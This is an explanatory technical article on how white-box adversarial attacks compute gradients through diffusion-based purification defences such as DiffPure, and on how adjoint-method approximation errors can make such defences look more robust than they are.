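# Approximate gradients through diffusion purification and the strength of white-box attacks

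## What is diffusion purification, and why does testing it require a gradient?

Diffusion purification defends image classifiers against images that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The defence adds random noise to each incoming image, runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. If the method works, the attacker's alteration disappears with the noise while the object in the picture stays recognisable. The classifier needs no retraining. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the form of the method that later attacks mostly target.

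Nobody can check such a defence against every alteration an attacker might try, so testers attack it themselves and count how often they fail. Their strongest attacks follow a gradient, the derivative that measures how each pixel affects the classifier's error. For DiffPure, this derivative passes through about a hundred runs of a large neural network. Computing it in the ordinary way takes a lot of memory, and for years most testers used an approximation instead.

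### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. For images, this is typically a photograph that the system mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. To measure robustness, researchers fix the size of the permitted change in advance. The most common limit, written $\ell_\infty \le \epsilon$, allows each pixel value to change by at most $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, it is 4/255. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but they defend it as a minimum test because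 a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

Within the limit, the attacker wants the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss the most:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the image, $y$ its true label and $S$ the set of permitted changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approach this maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

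$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}), y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same small step $\eta$, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, assuming that the attacker has the gradient of the system under attack.

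Guessing is a poor substitute for a gradient. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can use one backward pass through a network to work out which direction to change each of them. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the weakness of random trials with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure.

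Purification complicates the picture because it is random. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, the purifier and all their weights, on the principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The noise that the defence will draw is a legitimate exception. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, work under the same rule, by which the attacker knows the distribution of the noise and nothing more. Their remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). Because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients,

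$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

the attacker can run the random transformation $t$ several times, often 20, and average the gradients that result. For defences without a usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forward and differentiates a simple stand-in for it on the way back.

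Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard set called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size and different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack searches at random without a gradient. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein left out FAB and averaged each PGD gradient over 20 computations. They ran the full set on 49 published deterministic models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13. The randomised defences did no better, and one of them, built on an energy-based model, fell from a reported 47.6% to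 9.9%.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. The quantity of real interest is the share that would survive the best possible attack, and no tester can compute it for a network of realistic size. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, states the relation between the two from the attacker's side: the error rate that an actual attack achieves is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. Turned round, this gives

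$$\text{worst-case robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy},$$

apart from sampling noise. A weak attack therefore errs in one direction only. Every adversarial example it misses goes down as an image that the defence protected.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check. The tester modifies the defence so that it must have adversarial examples, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defence is not evidence that the defence is robust.

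Croce and Hein show how a bad gradient can make a classifier look robust. They used their version of PGD with cross-entropy loss to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 81.3% of clean images correctly, and measured a robust accuracy of 79.7%. The classifier's outputs were so large that the loss was almost flat, and the computed gradient was zero for nearly every pixel. With a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs, the same kind of attack lowered robust accuracy to 41.2%. This second attack also targeted nine wrong classes in turn, so the extra attempts could have contributed to the drop. A separate experiment confirms that the scale mattered. When Croce and Hein divided the outputs by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy loss began to work.

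### Gradient masking

A defence causes *gradient masking* when it lacks useful gradients for finding adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term *obfuscated gradients* for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes. They distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of non-differentiable operations or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients vary with the random draws made at test time. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it.

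Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues explain that masking gradients can make an attacker's optimisation fail without reducing the set of perturbations that fool the classifier.

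Gradient masking is likely if a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, beats a white-box one. Other signs are that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, or that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit. Athalye and colleagues caution that masking may occur without any of these signs.

A diffusion purifier is prone to stochastic gradients because it draws fresh noise for every image, and to vanishing or exploding gradients because it runs the same network dozens of times in succession. The tester can also introduce an incorrect gradient by replacing the purifier's derivative with an approximation. The purifier's true gradient may be useful, but the attack never uses it, and this has the same effect on the score as a defect in the purifier's own gradient.

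### How DiffPure works

DiffPure begins with noise. Given a possibly attacked image $x_a$, it computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta$ is a schedule that sets how quickly noise builds up. Time runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, practically pure noise. For the $\ell_\infty$ tests on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues stop at $t^* = 0.1$. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the schedule for a diffusion model of the same family, and it allows a rough calculation: at $t^* = 0.1$ the image shrinks to about 95% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The model works with pixel values between −1 and 1, a scale on which the attacker's 8/255 becomes 0.063. Typical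 noise on a pixel is thus about five times the largest change the attacker can make.

The classifier could not make much of an image in this state, so DiffPure next runs the reverse process, which follows a stochastic differential equation, an equation of motion with a random term:

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[\hat{x} + 2 s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable as a picture, and $\bar{w}$ supplies random jitter. The equation has no closed-form solution. Nie and colleagues solve it numerically with the Euler–Maruyama method, which moves backwards in time in steps of fixed length $\Delta = 0.001$. If $u_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $z_k$ a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, a single step is

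$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t_k)\left[u_k + 2 s_\theta(u_k,t_k)\right]\Delta + \sqrt{\beta(t_k)\Delta}\;z_k .$$

Going from $t^* = 0.1$ to 0 takes about 100 such steps, each with one evaluation of the network. On ImageNet, where Nie and colleagues set $t^* = 0.15$, it takes about 150 steps. The last image, $u_N$, goes to the classifier.

### Why it might be robust

Nie and colleagues offer two reasons to expect protection. One is a theorem about the noising stage. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of attacked images after the same treatment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far two distributions differ, never increases:

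$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)}{\partial t} \le 0,$$

with equality only when the two already coincide. With enough noise, clean and attacked images become nearly indistinguishable as populations.

The result is sound but does not settle much about a particular attack. It gives no rate, so we can't tell from it how close the distributions are at $t^* = 0.1$. It also applies to distributions rather than individual images, so the classifier can still get some purified images wrong even when the distributions are very close. The defender can't simply add more noise, because noise also destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the clean image and the purified one, which grows with $t^*$. In their experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

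Their other reason is randomness. The attacker cannot know which noise the defence will draw, and a perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. To test this, Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one that used the same diffusion model and $t^*$. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (from 89.0% to 90.8%), but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

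This large difference has two possible explanations. Randomness may protect the classifier, or it may only spoil the attacker's gradient, which would be stochastic gradient masking. Nie and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws because they found that using more did not lower robust accuracy further. This suggests that noise in the gradient is not the whole explanation. But averaging cannot remove an error that all 20 gradients share, such as one caused by a faulty method of differentiation.

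### The gradient as a product of a hundred Jacobians

To attack the whole defence, PGD needs the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to $x_a$, the image that goes into the purifier. *TARO* (2026), which deals with purifiers that run an optimisation loop, likewise requires a correct white-box attacker to optimise the complete composition of purifier and classifier, rather than rely on the classifier's gradient at the purified image alone.

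For fixed noise draws, each denoising step is an ordinary differentiable function, and the chain rule applies. Write $J_k$ for the Jacobian of step $k$, the matrix of derivatives of every pixel of $u_{k+1}$ with respect to every pixel of $u_k$. Then

$$\nabla_{x_a} L = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; J_0^{\top} J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{N-1}^{\top}\, \nabla_{u_N} L,$$

$$J_k = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t_k)\Delta\right) I + \beta(t_k)\,\Delta\,\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial u}(u_k, t_k).$$

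The computation runs from right to left. It starts with the classifier's gradient at the purified image and multiplies by each step's transposed Jacobian, from the last step back to the noised image. The factor $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ comes from the noising formula. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) write the same product as a recursion in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

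Each step adds the noise $z_k$ as a constant, so the noise does not appear in the step's Jacobian. It still affects the gradient because it changes the images $u_{k+1}, u_{k+2}, \dots$ at which the later Jacobians are evaluated. Each set of noise draws therefore has its own exact gradient, and EOT averages the gradients from several sets.

The gradient takes a lot of memory to compute because of the term $\partial s_\theta / \partial u$. No attack builds this matrix in full, which on CIFAR-10 would have more than nine million entries. Instead, backpropagation, the standard way of differentiating a neural network, multiplies a vector by the transposed matrix layer by layer. This requires the activations, which are the intermediate values that each layer of $s_\theta$ produced when step $k$ ran forward. Because the backward pass reaches the first denoising step last, ordinary backpropagation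 must keep the activations of all $N$ steps from the forward run until it has used them. The steps share one set of network weights, but each step has its own activations, so the memory for activations grows in proportion to the number of steps, written $O(N)$.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) report this memory use in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, where they sought perturbations that survive purification and so protect photographs from misuse by image generators. With a 2 GB diffusion model for 256×256 images, tracking gradients through only five consecutive denoising steps took up to 25 GB. At that rate, the 150 steps that DiffPure runs on ImageNet would need about 750 GB. Small images need less memory, but it can still run out. Du and colleagues measured ordinary backpropagation on one CIFAR-10 image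 through a purifier based on an energy-based model, which uses a different type of network. Memory use rose linearly with the number of steps, and beyond 150 steps the computation no longer fitted on their graphics card. The defence they wanted to test takes 1,500 steps.

The attack is also slow. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD updates with 20 noise draws for each, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) still uses the same setting. Against a purifier with 100 steps, this requires 400,000 forward evaluations of the diffusion model for every test image, and as many backward ones. Attackers can process the draws one after another, so using 20 need not multiply the memory required.

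Nie and colleagues report that before DiffPure, researchers had tested purification only with black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Lee and Kim likewise attribute the field's reliance on BPDA to the memory problem. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noised one. Its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

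### The robustness that DiffPure claimed in 2022

Adjoint gradients let Nie and colleagues run AutoAttack on their diffusion purifier, DiffPure, and compare the result with adversarial training, the established defence, in which a classifier trains on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The best adversarially trained model in their table that used no extra training data reached 65.24%. DiffPure also had higher robust accuracy than adversarial training on ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255.

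| Data set and classifier | DiffPure, robust accuracy | Best adversarially trained model without extra data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 39.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 43.18% | 35.50% |

This was a serious test by the standards of the time. Nie and colleagues ran both the ordinary version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised defences, with 20 noise draws per gradient, and reported whichever robust accuracy was lower. They also found that making the solver's steps ten times smaller barely changed the result. Because the attacks were slow, they used 512 test images, so a robust accuracy near 70% has a sampling error of about two percentage points.

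The larger uncertainty was that the table compared results from exact gradients with results from approximate ones. AutoAttack can exactly differentiate an adversarially trained classifier, which is a single network, but the attack on DiffPure depended on the adjoint gradient, a numerical approximation. Nie and colleagues expected this approximation to match the true gradient closely as long as the solver's numerical error stayed small. Later attacks on DiffPure, which changed other settings along with the gradient, lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 46.84% in Lee and Kim's test and 42.75% in Du and colleagues' test.

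## How does the adjoint method compute the gradient, and where do its errors come from?

To backpropagate through a purifier, an attacker needs the image that entered each denoising step, because the step's Jacobian depends on it. The adjoint method saves memory by storing only the purifier's final output. It then runs the denoising equation backwards, recovering the earlier images one at a time and updating the gradient as it goes. The recovered images differ slightly from the ones in the forward pass, so the gradient is slightly wrong.

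### The method for an ordinary differential equation

Physicists, numerical analysts and control engineers have used the adjoint method for decades, as Li, Wong and colleagues (2020) note in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*. It is easiest to follow without noise. Let $x(t)$ obey

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t)$$

from time 0 to time $T$, and let the loss $L$ depend only on the end point $x(T)$. The adjoint is the vector

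$$a(t) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x(t)},$$

which measures how much the final loss would change if something nudged $x$ at time $t$. At time $T$ it is simply the gradient of the loss at the output. The attacker wants $a(0)$, the gradient at the input.

Over a short interval $h$, the equation moves $x(t)$ to roughly $x(t) + h f(x(t),t)$. The chain rule then links the adjoint at the two ends of the interval:

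$$a(t) \approx \left(I + h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a(t+h).$$

Subtracting $a(t+h)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives a differential equation for the adjoint itself:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x(t),t)\right)^{\top} a(t).$$

A numerical solver can integrate this equation from $T$ back to 0. At each step it multiplies a vector by a transposed Jacobian, as backpropagation does.

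Solving the equation for $a$ backwards requires the values of $x(t)$ in reverse order. Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, point out that one must either keep $x(t)$ in memory or recover it. The adjoint method recovers it by solving $dx/dt = f$ backwards from $x(T)$, in step with the equation for $a$. It holds only one value of $x$, one value of $a$ and the activations from a single evaluation of $f$ in memory at a time.

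*MALI* (2021), which proposes a more accurate solver for such problems, distinguishes the adjoint equation from the numerical adjoint method. The equation is exact if $x(t)$ is exact, but the numerical method introduces errors because it has to approximate both $x(t)$ and $a(t)$.

### The method for a stochastic differential equation

DiffPure's reverse process also has a random term, and Li and colleagues extended the adjoint method to equations of this kind:

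$$dx = b(x,t)\,dt + \sigma(x,t)\,dW,$$

where $b$ is the drift, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $W$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path.

Li and colleagues had to define what it means to run a stochastic differential equation backwards. A stochastic integral adds up many small products of $\sigma$ and a noise increment, and its value can depend on where in each small interval $\sigma$ is evaluated. The Itô convention uses the value at the start of the interval, while the Stratonovich convention averages the values at the two ends. Li and colleagues show that reversing the signs of the drift and noise and simulating from the end point returns the path to its start if the equation is first converted from Itô to Stratonovich form, but not if it is left in Itô form.

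This difficulty does not arise for DiffPure because its noise strength, $\sqrt{\beta(t)}$, depends on time but not on the image, so the two conventions agree. The noise also does not appear in the adjoint equation or in each step's Jacobian.

The backward solve must also use the same noise as the forward solve, or it will follow a different path. Li and colleagues regenerate the noise from a single stored random seed with a procedure they call the virtual Brownian tree. To find the noise's value at a given time, the procedure repeatedly halves the interval and draws each midpoint from its known distribution given the two ends. The seed fixes every draw, so a second query returns the same value. *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs* (2021) introduced a replacement, the Brownian Interval, which was faster than the tree in every benchmark setting the paper reports.

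For a solver that takes $L$ steps, the stochastic adjoint method with the Brownian tree uses constant memory and takes time proportional to $L\log L$. Ordinary backpropagation takes time proportional to $L$, so attackers lose little speed by saving memory this way. A purifier with a fixed grid of steps could even store its noise, which for a CIFAR-10 image and 100 steps is about 300,000 numbers and takes up far less space than the network's activations.

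Li and colleagues also prove that the computed gradient converges to the gradient of the continuous equation as the step size goes to zero, provided that the drift and noise functions are smooth enough and the solver behaves well for all starting points in a bounded region. They verify the solver condition for the Euler–Maruyama method, which DiffPure uses. Their theorem gives no convergence rate, so an attacker cannot use it to determine whether a particular step size is small enough. They list the rate for general solvers as an open question.

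### DiffPure's augmented equation

Nie and colleagues apply this result to the purifier in their Proposition 3.3. They join the image and its gradient into one vector and solve for both at once. In the notation used for the reverse process, the system is

$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + 2s_\theta(x,t)\right]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w},$$

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[a + 2\left(\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x}(x,t)\right)^{\top} a\right].$$

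The purifier ran from $t^*$ down to 0, so the solver runs from 0 up to $t^*$, using the same noise path. It starts with the purified image and the classifier's gradient at that image. At $t^*$ it returns a reconstruction of the noised image and the gradient at that reconstruction. Multiplying this gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ gives the gradient at the attacker's image.

The proposition as printed lacks a minus sign in front of the Jacobian of the drift. The change of variables in its proof requires the sign, as does the formula for the true gradient elsewhere in the paper, so the equations above include it. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because Nie and colleagues used the adjoint solver in TorchSDE, a software library that Li and colleagues released.

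### The derivative of the equation and the derivative of the program

A purifier runs in a finite number of steps, and an attacker wants the derivative of that computation. The adjoint method approximates the derivative of the continuous equation that those steps discretize. Even a perfect solution of the adjoint equation would therefore differ slightly from the purifier's exact gradient.

In practice the backward solver also takes finite steps. DiffPure uses the Euler–Maruyama method with the same step size in both directions, so the adjoint gradient is easy to compare with the exact one. Both computations multiply by one Jacobian $J_k$ per denoising step, but they evaluate it at different images. The exact gradient uses the step's input, $u_k$. The backward solver runs the steps in reverse and has only an estimate of the step's output, $u_{k+1}$, so it evaluates the Jacobian at that estimate.

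An example with a single number in place of an image shows the effect. Take the drift $f(x) = x - x^3$, a step of 0.1, no noise and a starting value of 0.5. The forward step gives

$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.1\,(0.5 - 0.125) = 0.5375.$$

The derivative of this step with respect to its input is $1 + 0.1\,(1 - 3x_0^2)$, which equals 1.025 at $x_0 = 0.5$. The adjoint solver starts from the output and computes the same expression at 0.5375:

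$$1 + 0.1\,(1 - 3 \times 0.5375^2) \approx 1.0133.$$

The continuous equation can also be solved by hand, which gives a derivative of about 1.0194 over the same interval. The adjoint method's result therefore matches neither the derivative of the program nor that of the equation. The gap is only about 1%, but a purifier takes a hundred steps or more, so the error can accumulate.

In DiffPure, noise makes the images at the start and end of a step differ by more than the drift alone would. Each step adds noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}$ to every pixel. If $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, the usual schedule for this kind of diffusion model, this standard deviation is about 0.046 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.01 near $t = 0$. The attacker's budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on the same scale. At the noisy end of the process, the adjoint method therefore takes each Jacobian at an image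 whose error is similar in size to the attack. Whether this affects the gradient much depends on how quickly the network's Jacobian changes between nearby images.

### Errors in the recovered images

The backward solver also has to find its way back to the start. In the example, one Euler step backwards from 0.5375 gives

$$0.5375 - 0.1\,(0.5375 - 0.5375^3) \approx 0.4993,$$

not 0.5. The forward step used the drift at 0.5 and the backward step used the drift at 0.5375, so they do not cancel. The next backward step would begin from the wrong place, and its own error would add to the one already there.

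For equations without noise, Zhuang and colleagues write this reconstruction error as a sum of contributions from the forward and the backward solve. For solvers of odd order, which include Euler's method, the two contributions have the same sign in their expression and cannot cancel. They also demonstrate the error in two examples, using a standard solver at its default settings. On the van der Pol equation, a classic model of an oscillator, the backward path visibly departed from the forward one. When they used a random 3×3 convolution as the drift and an image as the starting point, the reconstructed image did not match the original.

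Extending the worked example to ten steps separates this error from the one in the previous part. The forward run ends at 0.8486, and the backward run from there returns to 0.5174 instead of 0.5. The table compares the resulting derivatives with the derivative the method would give if it kept the correct trajectory but still took each Jacobian at the end of the step.

| Derivative of the output with respect to the start | One step | Ten steps |
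|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative of the steps as run | 1.025 | 0.681 |
| Derivative of the continuous equation | 1.019 | 0.649 |
| Correct trajectory, Jacobian at the end of each step | 1.013 | 0.588 |
| Adjoint method, trajectory rebuilt from the output | 1.013 | 0.560 |

After ten steps, the adjoint value is 18% too low. Most of this error comes from evaluating Jacobians at the wrong end of each step, and the rest comes from drift in the rebuilt trajectory. Euler's method is first-order, so dividing the step size by ten would make both errors roughly ten times smaller.

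This error would not affect an attack on a single input value, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and 0.560 has the same sign as 0.681. But an image has thousands of entries, and the Jacobians mix them, so errors in the Jacobians can change the gradient's direction and flip the signs of some entries. PGD then moves those pixels the wrong way. A calculation with one variable cannot show how often this happens.

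Zhuang and colleagues measured how approximate gradients affect a related task, training image classifiers whose layers form a differential equation. On CIFAR-10, the network they trained with the adjoint method misclassified 9.8% of test images. Storing the forward trajectory and reusing it on the backward pass reduced this to about 5%, which they attribute to more accurate gradients. But another method they tested also stored the forward trajectory and still had an error of 9.3%. They attribute that result to the long chain of operations the method had to differentiate, which included the solver's search for a suitable step size. They also used smaller batches with this method. The experiment shows that the choice of gradient method can matter a lot, but not how much of the adjoint method's extra error came from reconstructing the trajectory.

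### Why a good purifier is hard to run backwards

Equations that pull nearby paths together are much harder to reverse than others, because running them backwards pushes the paths apart and enlarges any difference between them. Zhuang and colleagues express this through the flow, the function that maps the state at one time to the state at a later time. The derivative of the backward flow is the inverse of the derivative of the forward flow.

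The drift $x - x^3$ pulls nearby values toward a resting point at $x = 1$. Close to that point, each forward step of 0.1 shrinks the difference between two values to 0.8 of its size, while each backward step multiplies it by 1.2. Ten backward steps make an error about six times larger.

A purifier is designed to send a clean image and an attacked copy of it to nearly the same output, so it has to shrink the difference between them. The backward solver then has to recover the starting image from an output that retains little of that difference. The more strongly a purifier removes perturbations, the more the adjoint method magnifies its own errors in retracing the path, which makes stronger purifiers harder to test with it.

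The magnified error is in the recovered image. It affects the gradient only because the solver evaluates the network's Jacobian at that image. If the Jacobian were the same everywhere, the solver could still return a good gradient even if the recovered image were completely wrong.

### What DiffPure's Gaussian check could detect

Nie and colleagues tested their adjoint gradient on a problem with a known answer. They replaced images with single numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Adding noise to Gaussian data leaves it Gaussian, so the score has a simple formula and no neural network is necessary. Write $\alpha$ for $\alpha(t^*)$. The noised data then have variance $\sigma_{t^*}^2 = 1 - \alpha + \alpha\sigma_0^2$, and the true gradient of the purified value with respect to the noised one is

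$$\sqrt{\alpha}\;\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_{t^*}^2}.$$

They set $\mu_0$ to 0, tried five variances between 0.01 and 1, and compared this value with the adjoint gradient at several step sizes. The relative error fell steadily as the steps got smaller, and at the same rate for every variance. They concluded that the adjoint gradient closely matches the true one if the step is small.

The figures below show how strongly this simple purifier contracts. They follow from the formula if $t^* = 0.1$ and $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, and do not come from Nie and colleagues. The last column is the inverse of the gradient, the factor by which the backward equation enlarges an error at the output by the time it reaches $t^*$.

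| Variance of the data | True gradient | Enlargement of errors when run backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 12 |

The purifier pulls a noisy value back towards the data more strongly when the data's distribution is narrower. A variance of 0.001 would give a factor of about 110. Natural images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in many others, such as a checkerboard pattern of single pixels. A purifier should contract strongly in the directions with little variation, so reconstruction should be poor there.

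One might expect the Gaussian check to reveal this problem, at least at a variance of 0.01. It cannot, for a reason that is visible in the drift. With $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ for the mean and variance of the noised data at time $t$, the drift of the reverse process is

$$f_{\text{rev}}(x,t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\frac{(\sigma_t^2-2)\,x + 2\mu_t}{\sigma_t^2},$$

and its derivative with respect to $x$ is

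$$\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left(1-\frac{2}{\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

The derivative depends only on time, not on $x$, so the adjoint solver computes the same Jacobian whether or not it reconstructs $x$ accurately. The check would therefore have given the same result even if the backward trajectory had been completely wrong.

The check does test how well the solver handles changes over time, and the adjoint method does well on this. In the Gaussian case, the exact gradient of the discrete sampler is a product of factors taken at $t^*, t^*-\Delta, \dots, \Delta$, while the adjoint gradient uses factors taken at $0, \Delta, \dots, t^*-\Delta$, so the two products share all but one factor. With a step of 0.001, $t^* = 0.1$ and the same schedule, they differ by about 1% or less for each of the five variances. Changes over time are therefore unlikely to explain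 a large error in the adjoint gradient of a real purifier. A large error would more likely come from the way the network's Jacobian varies between images, which the Gaussian problem leaves out.

Nie and colleagues also compared the adjoint gradient with the derivative of the continuous equation, not with the derivative of the sampler as they ran it. In this example, the two derivatives are close at small step sizes. For a neural network, one can test the adjoint gradient directly on small problems by backpropagating through a short run with the noise fixed and measuring the angle between the two gradients. This test would include both the reconstruction error and the change in the gradient's direction, which an example with a single variable cannot show.

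### What the step-size check rules out

In their other check, Nie and colleagues cut the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001, and robust accuracy hardly changed. This is better evidence than the Gaussian check because it involves the real purifier and the quantity of interest. Smaller steps bring the two ends of each step closer together and make the reconstruction more accurate. If only moderate errors in the adjoint gradient had been making the attack fail on many images at 0.001, the attack should have become noticeably stronger at 0.0001, so the result counts against that explanation.

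Comparing two step sizes is less informative if the reconstruction was poor at both. In a direction where the backward equation enlarges errors a hundredfold, a solver error ten times smaller still grows to ten times the size of the original error before enlargement. Smaller steps would not reduce rounding errors, and taking ten times as many steps could introduce more of them. A finer grid also would not expose a programming mistake that affected both runs equally.

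The check changed the defence as well as the attack. Nie and colleagues used the same step size for purification and for the gradient, so at 0.0001 they attacked a purifier with about a thousand steps instead of a hundred. If the finer purifier was slightly more robust and the finer gradient slightly more effective, the changes could have offset each other. A cleaner design would keep the purifier at 100 steps and vary only the accuracy of its gradient. They also give no figures for the check and do not say which attack or how many images they used. With their usual 512 images, a difference of two or three percentage points could easily have been chance.

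### One adjoint call or a hundred

Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) came closer to this cleaner design in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, which mainly proposes a new purifier. They noticed that DiffPure's code calls the solver once for the whole reverse process, from the noised image to the purified one, and calls the adjoint solver once to come back. They wrote a version that calls the solver separately for each of the 100 steps and keeps the image after every step, so the gradient computation consists of 100 short adjoint calls.

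They attacked DiffPure with both versions, using the form of AutoAttack for randomised defences and 20 noise draws per gradient. In each case the separate calls made the attack stronger.

| Data set and classifier | Robust accuracy, one adjoint call | Robust accuracy, one call per step |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 76.56% | 64.06% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 26.56% | 20.31% |
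| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.88% | 28.13% |

Yeh and colleagues suggest that a single call hides information the attacker could use, but they do not explain how. Reconstruction error is a plausible explanation. With a single call, the solver retraces the whole path from the purified image, and each error carries over into the next step. With separate calls, it starts each step from an image the purifier actually produced, so errors cannot build up over more than one step. In the ten-step example, this is the difference between 0.560 and 0.588.

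The samples were small. The CIFAR-10 comparison used 64 images, so the drop of 12.5 points corresponds to eight images, and each of the two percentages has a standard error of more than five points. The drop on ImageNet is larger, and all three results are in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern. But changing how a program calls its solver can also alter other things, such as how it replays the noise, and the comparison does not separate their effects from that of the reconstruction error.

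If reconstruction is the cause, the result also helps to interpret the step-size check. Nie and colleagues used smaller solver steps but still rebuilt the entire path from the output, whereas Yeh and colleagues left the step size at 0.001 and removed the need to rebuild the path. Avoiding reconstruction would help even in directions where errors grow too fast for smaller steps to control.

Yeh and colleagues call the adjoint method a form of BPDA, a label that other researchers usually reserve for cruder substitutes. They acknowledge that their gradients remain approximate and that the robustness they report for their new defence may therefore be too high. Each short adjoint call still takes the Jacobian at the step's output image. They could have corrected this using the images they stored, since an attacker can rerun any step from its stored input and backpropagate through it in the ordinary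 way.

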